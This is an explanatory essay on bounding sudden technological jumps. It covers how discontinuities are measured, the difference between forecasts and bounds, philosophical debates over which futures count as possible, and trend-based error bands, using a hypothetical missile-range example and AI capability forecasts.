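# Setting bounds on sudden technological jumps that present evidence does not predict

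## What a technological jump is, and what it means to bound one

A technological jump, which researchers also call a discontinuity, is a single advance that moves some measure of a technology far beyond where past progress would have put it. Planners can usually ignore the possibility, because most measures change gradually and their trend is a decent guide to next year. Planning is harder when a jump would do great harm or make an expensive plan worthless, and nothing in the record suggests that one is coming.

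British civil servants face this difficulty with artificial intelligence. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five versions of the world in 2030 against which departments can test their policies. AI progress has slowed in two and continued in two, and in the fifth, "Take-Off", AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The report does not assess how likely each scenario is. An official planning the training of accountants up to 2030, for example, may find the trend somewhat reassuring. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI systems that do research, calls it "steady rather than sudden, so institutions can plan for it". The review adds that past trends may not continue, but the departure it describes is a plateau. The official is worried about a sudden acceleration, and needs to know how far AI could then get by 2030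 and how much notice there would be.

### Metric, trend and jump

A metric is a measured quantity that someone tracks over time, such as explosive energy per kilogram or a score on a test for AI systems. A trend is the path of the metric's past values, plus a rule for extending it, such as a straight line or growth by a constant percentage.

Suppose a neighbouring state's best missile flies 600 kilometres, and for decades that range has grown by 2 kilometres a year. The state then tests a missile that flies 660 kilometres, far enough to reach a city 650 kilometres from the border. The range has grown by 60 kilometres at once, which would have taken 30 years at the old pace, so this is a 30-year jump.

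AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the working rules of a research group that has collected historical cases, sizes jumps in this way and corrects for the time that has passed since the last reading:

$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past gain per year}} - \text{years since the last value}$$

In the group's example, a metric that normally gains 2 units a year has risen from 600 to 800 in the past five years. That gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the usual rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. The subtraction matters because progress often arrives in lumps. If the neighbour's missile range stays flat for ten years and then rises by 20 kilometres, the formula gives zero, because the range has only caught up with its trend of 2 kilometres a year.

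AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it represents at least ten years' worth of progress, and large if it represents at least a hundred. It reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from an established trend. Where past readings are sparse or widely scattered, a new reading far from the trend line should not be surprising, however many years the formula gives.

Measuring jumps in years of past progress lets us compare ships with explosives, but it doesn't work when there is no past progress to divide by. The first scooter of a new make takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such cases aside, arguing that an important novelty would normally also show up in some broader metric that people were already improving. For example, the neighbour's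 first missile began a new series, but the distance at which the neighbour could strike could already be tracked through its guns and aircraft.

Innovation scholars use "discontinuity" more loosely. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, found the word applied to very important inventions, inventions based on a new body of knowledge, unusual combinations of old knowledge, and dramatic gains in price or performance. They rightly advise against tying these together. An engine built on entirely new principles may leave missile range exactly on its trend, in which case the metric that concerns the city has not jumped.

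### Fast, accelerating and discontinuous progress

People often say "jump" when they mean that progress is fast or speeding up. The table gives missile range in kilometres over five years for each case.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 620 | 640 | 660 | 680 | 700 |
| Accelerating | 600 | 602 | 606 | 614 | 630 | 662 |
| Jump | 600 | 602 | 604 | 666 | 668 | 670 |

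Under fast progress, the city comes within range in year three, as a straight line through the earlier years would have predicted. Under acceleration, the yearly gain doubles every year, from 2 kilometres to 32, and the city comes within range in year five. In the bottom row, range grows by 62 kilometres in year three, which is 31 years of progress at the usual 2 kilometres a year. This is a 30-year jump, because one of those 31 years of progress was expected anyway. Range then returns to its earlier rate of growth.

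Statisticians have an equation that keeps the three apart. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* gives it in this form:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - T) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the metric at time $t$, $T$ is the moment of the break, $D_t$ is 0 before the break and 1 from then on, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random scatter. The yearly gain before the break is $\beta_1$, so fast progress means a large $\beta_1$. A jump is a change in level at the break, $\beta_2$, and an acceleration is a change in slope, $\beta_3$. The equation measures both changes relative to the old line, extended past the break. Dividing $\beta_2$ by $\beta_1$ gives the size of the jump in years. In the bottom row of the table, this is 60 divided by 2, or 30 years.

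One event can change both the level and the slope of a trend, and a forecaster then has to decide when to stop using the old rate. AI Impacts keeps the old rate after one jump and adopts the faster pace as the new trend after two consecutive jumps. A forecaster who always keeps the original rate will find jumps all along an accelerating curve. For example, the gain of 32 kilometres in the last year of the accelerating row equals sixteen years of progress at the first year's pace, but only two at the previous year's pace.

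Much of the argument about AI depends on this distinction. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI research, so that each advance would hasten the next. AI Impacts points out that such a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, although a quick enough loop would look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it. When an advance arrives is a separate question from how suddenly it arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction. It notes that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level) could arrive soon but gradually.

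A jump deprives planners of warning. In the accelerating row, gains of 4, 8 and 16 kilometres precede the gain of 32, whereas the bottom row has no sign of the jump before year three. Whether there is warning also depends on who is looking. Sarma and colleagues also describe the view that AI research could speed up inside laboratories before much of the result reaches the economy. Researchers in those laboratories would then see an acceleration where everyone else saw a jump.

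### How the measuring changes the answer

Suppose an observer of the accelerating row has readings only for years 0, 1 and 5. Between years 1 and 5, range rises from 602 to 662 kilometres. At 2 kilometres a year, that rise would have taken 30 years instead of four, so the formula returns a 26-year jump. An observer who has a reading for every year and updates the rate along the way never finds a jump of more than a few years. Park and Magee suspect that similar gaps in the data explain many of the dramatic improvements in the innovation literature, particularly in technologies that improve rapidly anyway.

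The assumed shape of the trend matters as much. Suppose a metric takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in successive years. If a forecaster projects a straight line from the average gain over the first five values, 3.75 a year, the last step looks like a jump of more than three years. The same step is unremarkable to a forecaster who expects doubling, because the series forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. AI Impacts assumes that a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential when in doubt. Choosing a less common curve can eliminate jumps. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the substantial jumps in the size of British warships disappear under a hyperbolic trend, which steepens towards a vertical line.

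AI capability is one example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests into a single capability score, on which the best systems had gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly in a straight line. The paper also fits a conversion from this score to the length of task a system can complete, measured by the time a human would need. By that conversion, a gain of 0.55 points multiplies task length by about 7.6. A system that arrived two years ahead of the trend would therefore score 1.1 points above it and handle tasks about 58 times as long as expected. Both figures describe the same two-year jump, provided the forecaster extends the score in a straight line and task length exponentially. A forecaster who extended task length in a straight line would report a far larger jump.

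Whether a technology jumps also depends on the metric. A new machine for cleaning cotton might change the amount cleaned per minute in a laboratory, the amount per worker per day, the cost, or the number of injuries, and a jump in one need not appear in the others. AI Impacts credits nuclear weapons with a jump of about seven thousand years in explosive energy per unit of weight, but no clear progress in energy per unit of cost. Because somebody with enough metrics to choose from can always find a jump, a planner does better to decide first which quantity the damage depends on. That quantity is range for the city, but it may be the price of a missile for a finance ministry that must pay for interceptors.

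Pass-or-fail metrics need particular care because they can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump. If a missile's range increases from 600 kilometres by 2 kilometres a year, the answer to "can it reach the city?" stays no for 25 years and then changes to yes between one test and the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes this formally with a system that has an underlying score $Z$, a task that has a threshold $\tau$, and a benchmark that records only whether $Z > \tau$.

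Researchers dispute how many of the sudden gains in language models come from this effect. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that sharp transitions give way to smooth improvement when researchers score the probability of the right answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) is evidence that thresholds cannot be the whole explanation. In one of its experiments, models trained to add numbers differed only in the random seed that set their starting point, yet their results fell into separate clusters, with little in between, even on a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes a study of twelve benchmarks, none of which showed the classic sharp transition. A sudden gain on a pass-or-fail test is therefore weak evidence of a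 jump in the underlying ability. The gain may still matter a great deal, because a smooth curve does not make the people in the city any safer, although the continuous metric gives them 25 years of warning.

### Baseline forecast, scenario, radical trajectory and bound

A baseline forecast is the path a metric is expected to follow if its past trend continues, with an error band based on the usual size of past misses. For the missile, the forecast is 620 kilometres in ten years, with a band of perhaps 610 to 630 if past tests have scattered a little. The band does not allow for a break in the trend. Even the baseline involves judgement. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has published figures for task length that many people extend as an exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models the same growth differently, multiplying gains from larger base models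 by gains from training in step-by-step reasoning. In that model, exponential progress ends if breakthroughs stop.

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, with or without a probability. "The neighbour buys a foreign engine in year two, tests a 666-kilometre missile in year three and then stalls for lack of parts" is a scenario. The engine, the money and the dates have to fit together. An account in which range rises slowly to 620 kilometres is also a scenario, because a scenario doesn't have to be dramatic. The Government Office for Science built its five scenarios by combining six uncertainties, including capability, security and adoption, and expects the real future to contain elements of each scenario.

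A radical trajectory is a described path that leaves the baseline's error band. A jump is only one way to leave it. The missile that flies 666 kilometres in year three is on a radical trajectory, and so is the missile that reaches 662 kilometres in year five by steady acceleration. Describing such a path does not imply that it is likely or that nothing worse could happen.

A bound is a limit on how far and how fast the metric could move, given what is known. It is not a prediction that the metric will move that far. Suppose engineers know the largest engine the neighbour can build and the energy in its fuel, and know that a new design takes two years to go from first test to deployment. They might conclude that range cannot pass 900 kilometres within ten years and that no new design can enter service in the next two. Physical, material and time limits of this kind are ceilings, and a bound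 is only as reliable as the ceilings it is based on. If range reaches 700 kilometres, a forecast of 620 is badly wrong, but a bound of 900 still holds. A higher bound is safer but can be too loose to be useful. A bound of 20,000 kilometres, halfway round the Earth, would never fail, but it wouldn't help a planner. With a bound of 900, the planner can conclude that the city at 650 kilometres needs a plan and that a town at 1,000 can do without one for the decade.

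The forecaster can say that the evidence gives no reason to expect more than about 620 kilometres, and also that nothing known rules out 900. These statements are compatible because a result can be unexpected without being ruled out. Published work on AI often does not set a bound. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four classes of scenario, from stalled to accelerating progress, and judge the evidence "insufficient to discount" any of them. They assign no probabilities. This is candid, but it leaves governments with a range from roughly today's systems to systems that broadly surpass humans, and no ministry can prepare equally for all of it.

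For this kind of uncertainty, Sarma and colleagues adopt the practice of defence planners, who prepare for plausible and consequential contingencies without first agreeing how probable they are. Whether a bound should carry a probability is contested. With or without one, saying that a jump is "not ruled out" is not very informative, because the phrase applies equally to a ten-year jump and a hundred-year jump until someone works out what each would require. To make the bound useful, the forecaster has to name the metric, give a size and a date, and show which known limits produced them, while leaving the expected range at 620 kilometres.

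## Decide whether to give a forecast or a bound

For the missile, the forecaster could give both a forecast of 620 kilometres, based on past tests, and a bound of 900 kilometres, based on the limits of engine and fuel. Often the evidence supports only one. A forecaster who picks the wrong one either invents a probability or withholds one that planners could have used.

### What each asserts, and how each fails

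A forecast gives the probability of different outcomes, for example a 90% chance that a missile's range in ten years will be between 610 and 630 kilometres. To defend it, the forecaster needs a record of similar cases and a reason to think the next case will resemble them. A bound only rules out outcomes that would contradict what people already know. To defend an upper bound of 900 kilometres, the forecaster needs data on the engine and the fuel, but does not need a record of past missiles. Planners use forecasts to weigh outcomes against each other, and bounds to decide which outcomes they can leave out.

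A single miss does not refute a forecast. If the missile flies 640 kilometres, this may be the one case in ten that the forecaster allowed for, so a fair test needs many cases. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives each of ten missile tests a 20% chance of failure, and then sees two fail, scores (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16.

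Jumps are usually too rare for this kind of scoring. Suppose one forecaster gives any technology a 1% chance of a jump per decade and another gives it 5%. Twenty unrelated technologies then go a decade without a jump. That would happen 82% of the time if the first forecaster is right and 36% of the time if the second is, so the result favours the lower figure only weakly.

A bound can fail in three ways. First, events can exceed it, as a flight of 910 kilometres would exceed a bound of 900. Second, it can include possibilities that available evidence already rules out. If published engine data excluded anything beyond 750 kilometres when the forecaster announced 900, a port 800 kilometres from the border that built shelters because of the bound didn't need them. Third, it can be too wide to guide anyone, as a bound of 20,000 kilometres would be. Critics can check for the second and third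 faults on the day of publication. They should, because survival is weak evidence that a bound was well chosen, given that any looser bound would have survived too.

### Two rules for admitting futures

To set a bound, a forecaster has to sort futures into possible and impossible ones. The philosopher Gregor Betz has worked out a method for this, with climate as his main example. *What's the worst case?* (Betz 2010) starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between certainty, risk and uncertainty. Under certainty we can say what will happen, under risk how probable it is, and under uncertainty only what is possible. "Possible" here means consistent with relevant background knowledge, as the climatologist Judith Curry explains in a 2019 essay on worst-case climate scenarios. The sorting can therefore change whenever somebody learns something relevant.

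Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, describes a dilemma between two rules. Under modal inductivism, a forecaster considers a future only if someone has shown it is possible. Under modal falsificationism, a forecaster considers every future that no one has shown is impossible. The second rule moves the burden of proof from the person who says something could happen to the person who denies it. The table applies both rules to the missile's range in ten years.

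| Possible future | What engineers know | Shown possible only | Everything not refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 km, on the old trend | Each step repeats past work | Admit | Admit |
| 700 km, with a foreign engine | The engine is on sale and fits | Admit | Admit |
| 850 km, with a much lighter casing | Nobody has tested such a casing | Leave out | Admit |
| 1,000 km | Engine and fuel cannot deliver it | Leave out | Leave out |

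The rules differ only in how they treat the lighter casing, and that determines whether the port at 800 kilometres falls within the maximum range. A forecaster who counts only what somebody has shown to be possible will tell the port that the maximum is 700 kilometres. People there will feel safe, although their only reason is that nobody has tested the casing.

Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, calls this the verificationist fallacy and gives a real example from sea-level planning. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, took its range of possible sea-level rise entirely from climate models that were known at the time to leave out the melting of the polar ice sheets. This gap in knowledge lowered the top of the range. The same rule would do the most damage with an unprecedented technology, where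 such gaps are largest.

Admitting every possibility that nobody has refuted has the opposite fault of including too much. The list would include the lighter casing, but also a casing made of a material nobody has described and any other idea that engineers have not yet examined. It would also grow as knowledge shrinks, so a forecaster who knew nothing about missiles would have to admit every range.

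Showing that something cannot happen is also harder than it looks. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up, its safety group addressed the fear that it might create black holes that would swallow the Earth. The group argued that no consistent theory allows microscopic black holes that are both stable and able to absorb matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe but the argument is flawed, because somebody might yet devise such a theory. Missile engineers would make the same mistake if they arrived at a limit of 900 kilometres by rejecting every design they could think of. A limit based on the energy in the fuel is better because it also covers designs that nobody has thought of, provided they burn that fuel.

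### What Betz proposes

Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, recommends that forecasters sort futures into three groups instead of calling them all "possible". Verified futures are those that somebody has shown to be consistent with background knowledge, and falsified futures are those that this knowledge excludes. The third group contains futures that people have described but neither verified nor falsified. Betz warns that "verified" means only that a future fits what is known, not that it will come about.

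The port now gets a more useful answer. Engineers have shown that 700 kilometres is possible and ruled out anything above 900, but they don't yet know whether 850 is possible. The port might pay for a study of casings before it pays for shelters. Curry suggests that unverified possibilities may be the most informative for managing risk, which seems right for jumps without warning signs.

Betz acknowledges that the scheme calls standard rules of decision into question. A cautious planner who always prepares for the worst possible case now has two candidates for that case, the 700 kilometres that engineers have verified and the 900 they cannot exclude. Choosing between them can matter as much as choosing to be cautious.

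Curry also suggests examining every link in the chain of events behind an extreme future, then asking whether physical limits allow both the outcome and its speed. Another of her checks is to count the assumptions that are "borderline impossible", meaning that experts dispute whether they are consistent with background knowledge. Her "plausible" worst case contains at most one of these, while a "possible" worst case may contain several, so long as it survives attempts to refute it. Curry says the count is rough because some assumptions hardly affect the result. But it would keep a forecaster from combining an untested casing, a doubtful fuel and an unlikely foreign sale and presenting the combination as the obvious case to plan for.

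### Which possibilities deserve to be taken seriously

The philosopher Joel Katzav shares Betz's preference for possibilities over probabilities in much of climate prediction, but rejects his definition of a possible future as one consistent with everything we know. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav objects that no climate study can check this, since even the most extensive uses only part of the relevant evidence. The test would therefore leave scientists with almost nothing to tell planners.

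Katzav also rejects the looser definition, common among philosophers of language, under which anything counts as possible unless we recognise that our knowledge excludes it. He imagines a six-year-old who wonders whether the six-year-old next door hacks into an offline computer game at night, while the computer is off. The child knows too little about hacking to rule this out. Katzav would call this ignorance and distinguish it from possibilities that deserve action.

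Katzav's own definition, in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2023), is that a statement is possible if nobody knows it to be false and it does not conflict with what we know, at least approximately, about "the basic way things are" in that domain, by which he means its circumstances and its laws or mechanisms. To call a future possible, a forecaster has to show that circumstances roughly like the present ones could produce it through mechanisms roughly like the known ones. For example, very simple models suggested long ago that greenhouse gases might delay the next ice age. By Katzav's account, climate scientists accepted the delay as a possibility only when models that crudely represented the structure of the climate system also produced it.

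A harder case is the idea that tall ice cliffs in Antarctica could collapse one after another and add substantially to sea level by 2100. Katzav thinks the evidence is too limited and conflicting to establish that the climate system can do this. He wants researchers to take some unsettled ideas seriously before planners have to. According to Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher who writes on precaution, scholars of the precautionary principle agree on a similar requirement, that a threat be a realistic possibility.

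Katzav's test is better for choosing what to prepare for than for finding the outer limit. An unprecedented jump may depend on a mechanism that nobody understands yet, and it would then fail the test until shortly before it happened. A future that fails the test can still happen, and Katzav does not claim otherwise. A forecaster can therefore set the bound to exclude only what existing knowledge rules out, then use Katzav's test to pick the futures within it that justify spending. If a rough stress calculation shows that the lighter casing could survive a launch, the port has reason to budget for shelters. If nobody has done that calculation, the port has reason to pay for it.

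### The case for giving probabilities anyway

Critics think that these methods throw away information. Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, points out that a model can be false in some respects and reliable in others. Astronomers who treat planets as points get their densities badly wrong but can still calculate their speeds. Climate models going back to the 1970s did well at predicting how temperature responds to greenhouse gases. Scientists also use models to estimate how much of past warming humans caused, because the models supply the pattern of warming that each cause would produce. Dethier argues that if model results showed only what is possible, scientists could conclude only that humans have possibly warmed the planet.

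Dethier also doubts that possibilists can deal with extremes. If models scatter around the truth in a bell curve, forecasters need fourteen of them for an even chance of seeing at least one result from the outermost 5%, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.51. Real sets of models have tended to reach the extremes less often than that. A probability curve fitted to their results, by contrast, gives some probability to extremes that no model reached. This is a good objection to counting an outcome as possible only if some model has produced it. It has less force against a bound based on physical limits, which does not require any model to reach the extreme.

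Katzav replies that we often cannot tell what a model's past successes imply about the part it gets wrong. Around 2010, climate models could simulate a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation this century only if modellers added about ten times the best estimate of the fresh water that had caused past collapses. A curve fitted to the results of such models has their shared flaw, including in its tails. Technology forecasts can have the same weakness. If ten forecasters all extend the old trend to get 620 kilometres, their agreement is no evidence against a jump, because none of their methods could have predicted one.

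On balance, Dethier is persuasive where forecasters can check earlier forecasts of the same kind against what happened, and Katzav is persuasive where the concern is a sudden change that the models leave out. Dethier likens probabilities to the extra decimal places that scientists keep while calculating and round off at the end. Forecasters could likewise use probabilities in their calculations and publish something less precise.

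Katzav reports that Frame and colleagues in 2007 and Frigg and colleagues in 2015 raised a more practical objection, that the method needs a rule for deciding which model predictions count as possibilities to take seriously. Katzav's definition is one such rule, although two competent forecasters could still disagree about whether their knowledge of a technology is "approximately" right.

Other critics worry about how people will use the scenarios. The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in 2001 that if experts publish scenarios without probabilities, users, who know less, will supply their own. Betz cites him as a prominent defender of putting numbers on uncertainty. Granger Morgan and David Keith, who work on energy and climate policy, later made a similar argument about energy scenarios. An official who receives missile ranges of 620, 700 and 850 kilometres without probabilities may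 treat them as equally likely or plan for the middle one. Governments could do the same with the OECD's AI scenarios, because the OECD refuses to attach probabilities to them.

Betz gives an example, though he uses it to warn against picking a single scenario. In 2015 an auditor reported to the German government that dismantling the country's nuclear power stations would cost between 29.9 and 77.4 billion euros. The operators had reserves of 38.3 billion. According to Betz, the economics minister concluded from the report that the reserves were sufficient. In effect, the minister gave every cost above 38.3 billion a probability of zero, which the auditor had not done.

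Users do supply probabilities, sometimes convenient ones, but experts may not be able to supply good ones. Betz describes a "guru fallacy", in which analysts collect probabilities from experts without checking that the experts know enough to estimate them. In one survey about the Atlantic circulation, the experts' answers violated the rules of probability. If the German auditor had invented a single figure, the minister would have had a different excuse. The auditor would have been more useful by telling the minister which probabilities the evidence could not support, including zero.

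### Probability ranges and the probability box

A forecaster who cannot defend a 5% chance may still be able to defend a range, such as "no more than 20%". Such ranges, called imprecise probabilities, lie between a full forecast and a bare bound. Curry notes that they require credible upper and lower limits on the outcomes, including the worst case, so a forecaster has to work out the bound first.

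For each value of a metric, a probability box gives the lowest and highest defensible probability that the metric will end up at or below that value. Suppose the test record supports at least an 80% chance that range in ten years will lie between 610 and 630 kilometres, and engineers are sure it will lie between 600 and 900. Nobody can say where between 600 and 900 the remaining 20% belongs.

| Range in ten years | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
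|---|---|---|
| At most 605 km | 0% | 20% |
| At most 620 km | 0% | 100% |
| At most 650 km | 80% | 100% |
| At most 800 km | 80% | 100% |
| At most 900 km | 100% | 100% |

The chance that the missile will fly farther than 650 kilometres, and so threaten the city, is therefore between 0 and 20%. The same bounds apply to the port at 800 kilometres, because the evidence so far gives no reason to treat the two distances differently. If engineers can also justify a chance of at most 5% that the missile will fly farther than 700 kilometres, the port's bounds narrow to between 0 and 5%, while the city's stay the same. The row for 620 kilometres is not useful, because the forecaster has not divided up the 80% inside the central range.

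The box also shows how forecasts and bounds are related. If the forecaster cannot defend any probability for the central range, the 80% drops to zero and only the bound of 600 to 900 kilometres remains. If the forecaster can defend an exact probability for every value, the two columns match and the box becomes an ordinary forecast.

Le Cozannet, Manceau and Rohmer (2017), in *Bounding probabilistic sea-level projections within the framework of the possibility theory*, set bounds on the probabilities of different sea levels in 2100 under high emissions. As Katzav describes it, they began with the IPCC's judgement that the rise had at least a 66% chance of falling between 0.52 and 0.98 metres, which left up to 34% for other levels. For the maximum rise, they took three values from the literature, 1.5, 2 and 5 metres, and weighted them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to reflect the growing disagreement about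 higher levels. Only the 5-metre estimate allows a rise of more than 2 metres, so the probability of such a rise is at most 0.1 × 34%, or 3.4%. That figure depends on the 0.1 weight, which is a judgement about how far experts disagree, so it is not a measured risk.

Katzav has two main complaints about the box. First, it inherits any fault in the IPCC's 66%, which came from the kind of model results he distrusts. Second, a low probability can be given to either an event that happens rarely or an event that nobody has shown can happen at all. The difference matters to a planner because more research could rule out the second kind of event but not the first. A forecaster can mark the difference by noting the source of each figure. If the central figure has no good source, the forecaster should drop it and give only the bound.

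### Choosing between them

If there are many comparable cases, and no reason to think the next one differs in a way that matters, the forecaster should give probabilities and check their accuracy against outcomes. If the record supports only part of the picture, as with the 80% above, a range or a box is the most the forecaster can defend. Sometimes the parties do not know, or cannot agree, how a system works or how likely its possible futures are. Kwakkel's *Managing deep uncertainty* includes both conditions in its definition of deep uncertainty. The forecaster should then give a bound, and should mark which futures inside it have been shown to be possible and which have only not yet been refuted. If nobody can defend a ceiling either, the forecaster should tell planners that there is no bound to give.

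The decision determines how much precision is worth seeking. Suppose an army needs a fuel depot for the next ten years and can put it 950 kilometres from the border at little extra cost. The bound of 900 kilometres is enough to choose that site, and a probability would not change the choice. If the port's shelters are worth building only when the chance of a longer-range missile exceeds 10%, knowing that the chance is between 0 and 5% is enough to decide against them, without a more precise estimate.

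A ministry that has to divide a fixed budget between missile defence and flood defence is in a harder position, because any division implies some view of how likely each threat is. If the evidence yields only a bound, the forecaster can work out how likely a jump would have to be to justify moving money from one budget to the other, but should not make up a probability for the jump itself. The ministry can then argue about whether the chance is above or below that figure, which is easier than agreeing on the chance itself.

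## Draw the ordinary forecast and its error band first

Suppose an adviser warns a finance ministry that a neighbouring country's missiles could cost half as much in five years, which would let the neighbour buy twice as many for the same money. If the price has been falling by 11% a year, it would fall by 44% in five years at that rate, so the adviser has described little more than the trend. If the price had barely moved for decades, halving would be extraordinary.

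A path is radical only by comparison with an ordinary one, so the forecaster has to draw the ordinary one first. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes disruptions as breaks in trends and recommends that forecasters collect enough history to recognise one.

### Choose the metric, the scale and the trend

The finance ministry has to pay for interceptors, so its metric is the price of a missile. The National Research Council also lists checks to make on the data, including whether they are recent and complete, how they were collected, and whether their source has an interest in how people interpret them. The product should also stay the same over the period. If newer missiles have better guidance, a flat price hides an improvement.

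Prices tend to fall by a percentage each year, so a logarithmic scale suits them. In base 10, a tenfold change is always one unit, a halving is 0.30 units, and a fall of 11% is 0.05 units. Missile range, which grows by a steady 2 kilometres a year, can stay on an ordinary scale.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimate the trend as the average of past yearly changes and extend it from the latest reading. This average is the total change divided by the number of years, so it depends only on the first and last readings, and a forecaster should check that neither is an outlier. The more common method fits a straight line through all the readings and extends that line, even if the latest reading is well off it. Farmer and Lafond report that their method is more accurate on average, especially a few years ahead.

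### Let the error grow with the horizon

Their model is called a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the price in year $t$, and $y_{t-1}$ is its value a year earlier. The drift $\mu$ is the average yearly change, which is negative when the price is falling. The noise $n_t$ is that year's surprise, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $s$. Surprises accumulate in this model, so if a factory fire raises the price this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. In the straight-line model, the price is expected to return to the line, so forecasts for the distant future look almost as certain as forecasts for next year.

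The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is $y_t + \hat{\mu}\tau$, where $\hat{\mu}$ is the drift estimated from $m$ past yearly changes. It can go wrong for two reasons. Each of the $\tau$ coming years brings a surprise with variance $s^2$, which adds up to $s^2\tau$. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with variance $s^2/m$, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which contributes $s^2\tau^2/m$. Adding the two and taking the square root gives

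$$\text{standard error} \approx s\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

Suppose the missile's price has a yearly noise of 0.1 units, and the ministry has data on twenty past changes and wants to forecast the price five years ahead. Then $\tau + \tau^2/m$ is 5 + 1.25 = 6.25. Its square root is 2.5, so the standard error is 0.25 units, or a factor of about 1.8. If a missile costs 1 million dollars today and the drift is −0.05, the central forecast is about 562,000 dollars. The range within one standard error of that forecast is 316,000 to 1 million dollars. The range within two standard errors, which should cover about 95% of outcomes, is 178,000 to 1.78 million dollars.

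The formula also works for range. If yearly gains scatter by about 1.6 kilometres around their average of 2, a ten-year forecast based on a twenty-year record has a standard error of about 6 kilometres. The 90% band is then close to the 610 to 630 kilometres used so far.

### Take the error from past forecasts

Forecasters choose a trend line to fit past data closely, so its errors on those data are a poor guide to its future errors. A backtest gives a better guide. Forecasters pick an earlier year, make a forecast using only what was known then, and compare it with what followed. If each forecast uses five yearly changes, 21 annual prices yield 120 practice forecasts. These overlap heavily, however, so one odd year can distort dozens of them.

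Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and foods, and pooled the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts for up to twenty years ahead, each based on five yearly changes in cost. They divided each forecast's error by the recent noise in that technology's costs so that errors for milk and transistors could be compared.

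The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond explain the gap by assuming that part of each year's surprise carries over into the next. They write the noise as $n_t = v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$, where $v_t$ is the new surprise and $\theta$ is the share that carries over. They chose $\theta = 0.63$ to make the predicted errors match the observed ones, so the match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. But this one value worked well at nearly all twenty horizons, and the spread of the errors also had roughly the predicted shape.

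When the record and the forecast horizon are both long, the correction multiplies the standard error by $(1+\theta)/\sqrt{1+\theta^2}$, which is about 1.38 when $\theta$ is 0.63. The missile's standard error rises from 0.25 to 0.34 units, and 0.34 units corresponds to a factor of 2.2 in dollars. Its 95% band widens to a range of 115,000 to 2.75 million dollars.

The table applies the corrected formula to four of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, five years ahead, using each one's full record.

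| Technology | Expected fall in cost | One standard error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | 10% | 1.07 |
| Solar modules | 39% | 1.6 |
| Transistors | 92% | 2.2 |
| DNA sequencing | 98.5% | 21 |

A halving of cost in five years would be far outside the error band for milk but well inside the one for solar modules. Technologies that improve faster also tend to vary more around their trend, so their forecasts need wider bands.

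Later evidence allows a rough check on one of these forecasts. Farmer and Lafond put solar modules at 82 cents per watt in 2013, and a fall of 10% a year would have brought them to about 30 cents in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical module cost for 2023 of 26 cents, in 2020 dollars. That is close to the central forecast, but a single result can't show whether the error band was the right width.

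Many forecasters prefer experience curves, which tie cost to cumulative production instead of time, with cost falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues ran a similar backtest on 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). Experience curves did only slightly better than a simple time trend, even though their forecasts used the actual figures for later production. The two methods give almost the same forecast when production grows exponentially, as it usually does.

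Time trends and experience curves give different forecasts when growth in production slows. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036 at current growth rates, so their growth has to slow before then. A time trend puts solar electricity at about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2050, while an experience curve gives 12 to 15 dollars under plausible scenarios for cutting emissions.

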